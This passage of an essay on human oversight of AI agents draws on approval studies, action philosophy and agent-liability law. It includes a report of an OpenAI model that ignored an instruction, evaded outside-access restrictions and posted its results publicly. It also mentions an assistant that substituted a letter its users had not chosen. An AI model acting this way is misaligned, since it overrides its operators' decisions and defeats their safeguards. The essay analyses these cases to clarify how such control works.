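| Instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Instruction and consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

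The approval rate for acceptable requests divided by the rate for unacceptable ones measures how strongly an approval indicates that a request was acceptable. This ratio is about 1.7 (91.7 / 55.0) with the short description and about 3.5 (85.8 / 24.2) with the consequence view. Since half of the requests were acceptable, about 63 per cent of those approved with the short description were acceptable, compared with 78 per cent of those approved with the consequence view.

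The evidence for giving people more information is therefore fairly good, but the evidence for stating the consequence rather than supplying a complete log is weaker. After adjustment, unsafe approvals were 7.9 percentage points lower when the consequence was stated, but the plausible range ran from a reduction of almost 20 points to an increase of almost 4. When the problem depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 such requests with each version.

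The study was also not preregistered, and its participants made only twelve decisions. Someone who reads the consequence carefully at first may not do so by her fiftieth request. At 33 seconds each, 50 decisions would take nearly half an hour.

### Making actions reversible

An action that can be undone gives the person more time to control its result, as free cancellation does for the traveller.

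Reversibility may also make people more willing to intervene while the agent is working. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) first watched eight people use an agent that did a spreadsheet task in steps. All eight liked being able to correct a single step, but five hesitated to do so because they couldn't predict what else would change and had no way to go back. The researchers then built PISTA, an agent that made a new version of the work when a correction affected later steps and kept the old one, so people could switch between them. In a second study, 15 of 16 people used this feature.

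That is good evidence that people want to be able to undo actions, but it doesn't show how much the feature improved their control, because PISTA differed from the comparison agent in several other ways. The main argument for reversibility is still the logical one, that a person who can undo something has more influence over the outcome.

Knowing which actions are irreversible also helps designers decide where to ask for approval. In a February study, Anthropic estimated that 0.8 per cent of the actions its agents took through its programming interface were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that took 250 actions would need to ask for approval about twice. The estimate relies on Claude's own classification of the actions, and nearly half of them came from software engineering, where work is unusually easy to undo. An agent that books travel or sends emails would probably have to ask more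 often.

### Pausing at decisions that matter

PISTA paused when it was about to alter data or formulas, or to make a choice that would affect later steps. It grouped smaller operations together rather than pausing for every change to a cell. At each pause, it explained what it had done and let the user question or change it.

Sabouri and colleagues compared PISTA with an agent that did everything at once and then summarised the result. The 16 participants felt more in control with PISTA, and 12 said it gave them a stronger sense of owning the spreadsheet. Participants also explained more fully what the agent had done and why, which suggests that they understood the work better.

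The results of the work hardly differed between the two agents. On average, people completed 53 per cent of the required parts with PISTA and 50 per cent with the other agent, and noticed 2.1 problems per session compared with 1.8. The scores varied widely and the study was small, so PISTA could have helped more than this or not at all. When people corrected a single step with PISTA, their instructions were about 13 words long, compared with about 28 for the instructions they gave the other agent. This improved their actual control because changing something specific took less effort.

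Pauses can also make people less careful. One participant, who trusted PISTA more because it showed its steps, "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" in checking them.

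## When a system can be said to act on a person's intentions

Once the agent has booked a room in Lisbon, the traveller might say that it acted on her intentions. She could mean any of three things:

- The agent did what she intended.
- It did so because she intended it.
- Its act counts as her own.

An automated agent's action may bind a person without carrying out her intention. For example, the agent might buy her a ticket for next year's conference because it correctly predicts that she will want one, although she has formed no intention for it to carry out. Her own account is not enough to establish whether the agent acted on her intention, since people may say they caused a machine's action without feeling that they caused it.

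### Why a matching result is not enough

In *Freedom to Act* (1973), Davidson imagines a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens and the other man falls. The climber's desire brought about what he wanted, but he didn't drop the man intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain because a mental state causes the result that fits it, but not in the way that would make the action intentional.

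Even if the climber had formed an intention rather than only a wish, he might not have let go intentionally. He could decide to let go in a minute's time and be so horrified by his decision that his hands open at once.

Software can produce the same pattern. Suppose the traveller's message, "book a cheap hotel near the conference", crashes the agent's search tool. A recovery routine then submits an old test booking, which happens to be for a cheap room two streets from the venue on the right nights. She gets what she intended, and her intention caused the booking, since without it she wouldn't have sent the message that crashed the tool. But the agent didn't act on her intention. She couldn't tell this from the confirmation email, and her next request might get her a room in the wrong country.

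A chain can also go wrong after the person has acted. Davidson borrows an example from Daniel Bennett in which a man shoots at his victim and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs that trample the victim to death. The man fired intentionally and the victim died as a result, but not in the way the man intended. Similarly, the agent might send the traveller's booking to the wrong hotel, which is full and passes it on to a partner hotel next to the venue.

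Davidson despaired of stating exactly what the right way is. Other philosophers have tried, and their proposals mostly concern guidance, means and knowledge.

### Guidance throughout the task

The climber's wish sets off the movement and then has no further influence on it. If he had wanted to lower the man slowly, his hands would have opened just the same. Many philosophers therefore require that the intention guide the act throughout, so that a different intention would have led to a correspondingly different act.

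The crashed booking fails this test, because the traveller would have got the same room if she had asked for a beach resort. An agent that works properly passes it. If she writes "Porto", the agent searches in Porto, and if she sets a price limit, it excludes hotels above that limit. She doesn't have to be present during the search, because the results still depend on what she wrote.

A person's instructions to an agent express only what she intended when she gave them. If she changes her mind without telling the agent, it will keep following those instructions.

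In *The Problem of Action*, Harry Frankfurt (1978) argued that people can guide something without interfering with it. His example is a driver coasting downhill. The driver may be happy with the car's speed and direction and never touch the controls, but he guides the car as long as he is ready to step in. A traveller who follows the agent's progress and could stop it is in a similar position. If she is asleep on a plane, only her stored instruction guides the agent.

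Guidance by a person's intentions may not be enough if it depends on someone else's decisions. In *Holistic Explanation* (1979), Christopher Peacocke imagined a neurophysiologist who reads a patient's intentions from his brain and chooses to stimulate the nerves that produce the intended movements. The movements vary with the patient's intentions as they should, but Peacocke denied that the patient acts intentionally, because the movements also depend on the neurophysiologist's decisions.

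In *Natural Agency*, John Bishop (1989) proposed a less restrictive test, based on who receives feedback about the movement and corrects it. If the feedback goes to the patient, the act can still be his. By this test, the traveller doesn't make the booking herself, because the agent, rather than the traveller, detects that a hotel has sold out and picks another. Someone who moves a cursor through a brain-computer interface has a stronger claim to be acting herself, at least if she can see the cursor drift and steer it back.

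### Means and knowledge

Bennett's example of the pigs shows that how a result comes about matters too. *Intentional Action* (Alfred Mele and Paul Moser, 1994) requires that the process producing the result not differ significantly from the one the person had reason to expect.

Someone who delegates a task leaves open most of how to do it, so this requirement has to allow for means she never thought about. The traveller doesn't know or care which websites the agent will search. But she would care if it got a low price by claiming she was a student, or cancelled her flight to get a package deal. Although she never ruled these out, they conflict with other things she intends, such as being honest with the hotel and flying home on Friday.

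On Bratman's account, a person's other intentions limit how she can carry out a plan. So it is reasonable to treat means as within what she intended if they fill in her plan without conflicting with those other intentions. This test is hard for an automated agent to apply because most of her other intentions aren't in the message she sends it.

Anscombe also held, in *Intention* (1957), that people who act intentionally know what they are doing without having to observe themselves. If a man is sawing a plank and doesn't know that it belongs to Smith, he is intentionally sawing a plank but not intentionally sawing Smith's plank, even though both descriptions are of the same action.

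The traveller likewise knows without looking that she is having a room booked. But she has to read the email, as a colleague would, to find out that she has paid 118 euros to a hotel by the river. She got a room intentionally, but she didn't intentionally pay that hotel.

Anscombe also imagined someone who directs the construction of a building purely by giving orders, without seeing it or receiving reports. If the workers obey him, he can know what they are building in the way that people know their own actions. He can know this only because he has decided everything himself, whereas the traveller has decided very little.

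Davidson's example of a man making carbon copies counts against a strict version of this condition, since he may be making the tenth copy intentionally without knowing that it is coming through. But he knows that he is trying to make ten copies, whereas the traveller isn't trying to pay the hotel by the river.

Whether the agent acts on her intention therefore depends on how we describe what it does. It acts on her intention to have a cheap room near the venue, but not on an intention to stay by the river, because she can't have that intention until she has read the email.

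### Acting through a proxy

The booking might still count as her act. Kirk Ludwig's *Proxy Agency in Collective Action* (2014) examines how one person's act can count as the act of another person or a group. When a spokesperson reads out a statement, the company has announced something, even if none of its directors spoke.

Ludwig's explanation starts from rules that create new kinds of act. Pushing a piece of carved wood is a move in chess only because the players follow the rules of chess together. The role of spokesperson depends on rules in the same way. People treat what a spokesperson says, on certain occasions and within certain limits, as the group's announcement. The members still contribute to the announcement, because the role exists only as long as they accept it.

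Hotel bookings also depend on shared rules. Entering a name and card number in a form reserves a room only because hotels and guests treat it as a reservation. If hotels accept forms that software has filled in for a guest, such a form can count as the guest's booking even if she did not know which hotel it was for.

This explanation doesn't cover everything a person might delegate. The traveller could marry by proxy in a few places, but she couldn't run a marathon that way, because no rule can make someone else's running count as hers. A thank-you note is harder to classify. The agent can write and send one, but if she never thought about the organisers, it is doubtful that she has thanked them.

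For transactions that rules create, such as sales, it seems to be enough that the people on both sides accept a machine's output as its owner's. The owner of a vending machine sells drinks through it even though the machine understands nothing. Unlike Ludwig's spokesperson, software may neither understand its role nor act in it on purpose, but these transactions don't seem to require that.

### Supervision, tracking and tracing

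In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), Sven Nyholm accepts that self-driving cars have a limited kind of agency. They pursue goals within one domain and follow rules under the authority of people who can stop them or take over. Nyholm concludes that such a car is collaborating with people rather than acting alone, and that the people are in charge because they set its goals and supervise it.

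Who supervises an automated system depends on how its tasks are divided. If a driver has to watch the road while the car steers, the driver supervises. If a passenger only names a destination while the company monitors the car and updates its software, more of the responsibility falls on the company. Control of an AI agent is divided in a similar way, since the user sets the goal and can cancel the task, but the developer can change how the agent behaves without telling the user.

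A supervisor may also have authority without using it. The professional testers who approved most of the dangerous commands were formally in charge of the coding agent, but it would be odd to say that the agent acted on their intentions.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, wanted a standard that nobody could meet just by sitting in front of a button. They wrote mainly about autonomous weapons, and proposed two conditions:

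- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
- Tracing: at least one person involved in its design or use understands what it can do, and understands that she can be morally responsible for its effects.

In the hotel example, tracking means that the agent avoids steep hills once it has been told about the traveller's bad knee, and stops searching if the conference moves online. This doesn't require anyone to watch each step. Tracing requires someone to have understood that an agent might count a hotel three kilometres away as "near". The traveller may not have understood this, but someone at the company that built the agent probably did.

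Tracking resembles guidance, but a person's reasons can favor something other than what she intends. In Yang's experiment, the assistant that replaced the cancellation letter with a suspension letter arguably served the reasons people had given for backing the startup, but it frustrated their decision to leave. A system could respond to someone's reasons better than she does and still fail to act on her intentions.

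It is also unclear whose reasons the system should track. The traveller wants a short walk, her employer wants a low price and the company running the booking site wants a commission. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2020) ordered people's reasons by how directly they bear on what a system does, from a driver's immediate intentions to the general aims of a society. This ordering helps to identify the conflict, but someone still has to decide whose reasons should prevail.

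### Is the system an agent in its own right?

So far, the person has supplied the intention and the system has carried it out. One might object that a system which chooses its own means is acting on its own decisions. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, supply much of the material for this objection. They describe agency as a set of capacities that come in degrees:

- representing the world
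- pursuing goals
- forming expectations about what different actions would achieve
- making decisions
- planning and monitoring one's progress
- learning from results
- doing all of this without outside control

Even a robot vacuum cleaner is arguably an agent of a very limited kind. More capable systems have more of the capacities that agency involves, and they need them. A driverless taxi would be useless if passengers had to specify every action, so they name a destination and the car works out the rest. Someone might ask an AI agent for a cinema ticket, and it might look up showings and reviews, consider what it has learned about that person's taste, and pay, without being told to take any of those steps.

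The agent compared forty hotels, picked one and paid for it. One could therefore argue that the decision was the agent's own and that the traveller only prompted the booking, as a friend's remark might prompt someone to book a holiday.

An agent in its own right can act for someone else. A human travel agent uses her own judgement to compare hotels, but she books a room because her client wants one, and she would have booked one in Porto if the client had asked for that. The client's intention is still part of the explanation for the booking, even though the travel agent chose the hotel.

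Chai and Railton note that, for now, people mostly specify the goals of AI systems, which form only the plans and smaller goals needed to reach them. This supports the idea that the systems act on people's intentions, but the support weakens as the goals get broader. If someone tells a system to "grow the business", nearly everything important depends on the plans and smaller goals the system forms. Many different intentions could have led to the same instruction and the same actions, so the person's particular intention explains little of what the system does.

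A system might also have intentions in Bratman's sense. If it settles on a hotel, stops weighing the alternatives and plans around its choice, that choice works in some ways like an intention, whether or not the system is conscious. The traveller is then more like the patient with the neurophysiologist, which weakens her claim to have made the booking herself. The system could still be acting on her intention, as long as its commitments depend on what she asked for.

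### A model that disobeyed an instruction

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a case where that dependence broke down. The company was testing a model designed for very long tasks on a public benchmark, which involved training a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit results publicly. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and got around restrictions on outside access to do so. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it.

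For most of the task, the model did what OpenAI wanted. It looked for a significant improvement because OpenAI had asked it to, and it found one. But the public posting fails every condition. OpenAI's intention didn't guide that step, since the model posted despite an instruction that ruled it out. The model also defeated a safeguard in order to post, which can't have been part of OpenAI's plan. And presumably nobody at OpenAI knew about the posting beforehand.

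OpenAI's request did cause the posting, but the case differs somewhat from the climber's. The climber's hands just opened, whereas the model spent an hour looking for a way to submit its results, in pursuit of a goal it had found in the benchmark's instructions. If it acted on anyone's intention, it was that of the people who wrote those instructions, even though they weren't using the model. The model also chose between two conflicting instructions and persisted with its choice, which gives some support to the view that such systems are agents in their own right.

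On Ludwig's account, the model was like a spokesperson who publishes something her employer told her to keep private. She has exceeded her role, but outsiders who don't know its limits may reasonably assume the announcement came from the company.

The tracking condition also isn't met, because the model didn't respond to whatever reasons OpenAI had for keeping the results off the public site. The tracing condition probably is met, because people at OpenAI designed the model to persist at long tasks and monitored its use, knowing that tests can miss problems. So OpenAI can be responsible for an act that nobody there intended.

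Afterwards, OpenAI paused access to the model and improved its safeguards. It also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and trained the model to remember them better. OpenAI doesn't say that forgetting explains the posting, but the finding means an agent can start a task guided by a person's intention and finish it without that guidance.

### The programmer's state of mind

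Courts mostly need to decide whose act something was and what follows from that, and they can often do so without finding that the machine had an intention. A leading example is *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020.

B2C2 used a program to trade cryptocurrencies on Quoine's platform. In April 2017, a fault cut the platform off from outside market prices. The platform then began closing the positions of some customers who had traded with borrowed money, and bought ether for them at the best price on offer. B2C2's program had a fallback price for when it lacked market data, and sold them ether at that price, about 10 bitcoin per ether. This was roughly 250 times the market rate of about 0.04 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

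Quoine argued that the trades were invalid because the customers had made a mistake that B2C2 knew or should have known about. But no human at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened. The majority of the judges noted that the program was deterministic, meaning it always produced the same output from the same input. They held that for such a program, the state of mind that matters is the programmer's, from the time he wrote the program until the contract was formed.

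The programmer, Maxime Boonen, had set the extreme price as a precaution. The majority found that he hadn't expected it to apply only when another trader had made a mistake, and hadn't meant to exploit one. They also thought the customers' mistake was about how the platform would behave rather than about the terms of the trades. Quoine had therefore broken its contract by cancelling the trades. In a dissent, Jonathan Mance argued that the court should consider what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and that such a trader would have thought something had gone badly wrong.

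In Pacherie's terms, the majority looked for a distal intention. Boonen had decided in advance what the program should do in certain circumstances, so his state of mind was relevant to every trade it made in them. This approach works less well for an AI agent, because nobody decided that a request for a cheap hotel should lead to the one by the river, and the same request might lead to a different hotel tomorrow.

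### Attribution without a state of mind

The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (UNCITRAL, 2025), which the United Nations' commission on international trade law adopted in 2024, takes another approach. It has no legal force in a country until that country chooses to enact it. It covers systems that can act without a human reviewing or intervening in each action, including systems that aren't deterministic.

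Under the model law, the parties to a contract can agree on how to attribute a system's actions. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry it out, and an unexpected result doesn't by itself change that. To identify the user, a court can consider who deployed the system, who controlled how it operated and who benefited. An action can be attributed to the user even if she didn't know about the individual steps, and the court doesn't need to determine what she was thinking.

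UNCITRAL describes automated systems as tools with "no independent will", and its guide explains that one article avoids the word "decision" for this reason. This description is a starting point for assigning legal consequences, and doesn't refute Chai and Railton's account of agency. For cases where a person's state of mind matters, the drafters considered a rule directing courts to look at how the system was programmed and the circumstances in which it was put into operation, much as the Singapore court looked to Boonen. They decided to leave this to judges.

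Attribution doesn't settle who has to pay. An optional article prevents the other party from relying on an action if two things are true: the user couldn't reasonably have expected it, and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. Suppose a country had enacted this article, and the traveller's agent made one of three unwelcome bookings:

| What the agent books | Could she reasonably have expected it? | Should the hotel have known that she didn't? | Can the hotel rely on the booking? |
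|---|---|---|---|
| A room 2.8 km from the venue | Probably | No | Yes |
| One room in Porto | No | No | Yes |
| Sixty rooms for one guest | No | Yes | No |

She didn't intend the booking in Porto any more than she intended the sixty rooms, but the hotel there did nothing wrong and had no way of knowing this. The article therefore protects people who deal with her agent in good faith, even when the agent has plainly failed to do what she intended. Other rules, such as consumer law or the law on mistakes, might still help her. She might also have a claim against the company that supplied the agent, but the model law doesn't address such claims.

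The optional article might also have changed the result in Singapore. The customers could hardly have expected to pay 250 times the market price. A court would have had to ask what B2C2 should have known, a test closer to Mance's approach than to the majority's.

Europe has similar proposals. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) notes that the European Law Institute adopted model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts in 2025. The paper's own terms for businesses were still a working draft in May 2026, and neither text is legislation.

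### A user's permission and a website's refusal

A person can permit her agent to use her account on a shopping site, but the site's owner may object. Amazon objected when Perplexity, an AI company, released Comet, a web browser with an assistant that could shop on Amazon for its users. Amazon had already told Perplexity that it didn't authorise this. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that Perplexity declined to label the assistant's visits so that Amazon could recognise and block them. In November 2025 Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law.

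On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems until the case was decided, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). As Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) describes her ruling, an agent might be breaking the law if it accesses a website that has prohibited it, even with the user's permission.

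Perplexity appealed. At the hearing, appeal judge John Hinderaker asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?", according to a report carried by Stockopedia. The court overturned the order on 4 August without needing to answer that question. The federal law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges held that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supported Perplexity, concluded that "thorny" questions about an AI's intent were irrelevant to the case.

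With the assistant ruled out, either Perplexity or the user must have accessed Amazon's computers, and the judges decided it was the user. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), they reasoned that Perplexity may receive screenshots and send the assistant instructions, but that this alone doesn't amount to entering Amazon's computers. They also worried that, under Amazon's theory, ordinary users could be committing a crime by helping Perplexity get in.

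The court thought Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity had accessed its computers at all, so it didn't decide whether a user's permission outweighs a website's refusal. It limited its ruling to the meaning of "access" in this law and on these facts, and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways.

A software industry group that backed Amazon's request for a rehearing said the judges had overlooked evidence of Perplexity's control over the assistant. It also argued that the ruling made it very uncertain when a company is responsible for what its agent does, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The point about control has some force, because the assistant depends on instructions from Perplexity's servers as well as from the user. But the court left its ruling in place on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals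 Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. Eslinger's *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (2026) reports that on 1 December a judge rejected parts of Amazon's amended lawsuit but let its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed.

Treating the assistant as a tool helped Perplexity, but it also meant that the user was the one who accessed the site. The judges noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. In comments published with McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against those users. If it did, someone who had only asked for batteries might be held responsible for pages the assistant opened without her knowledge.
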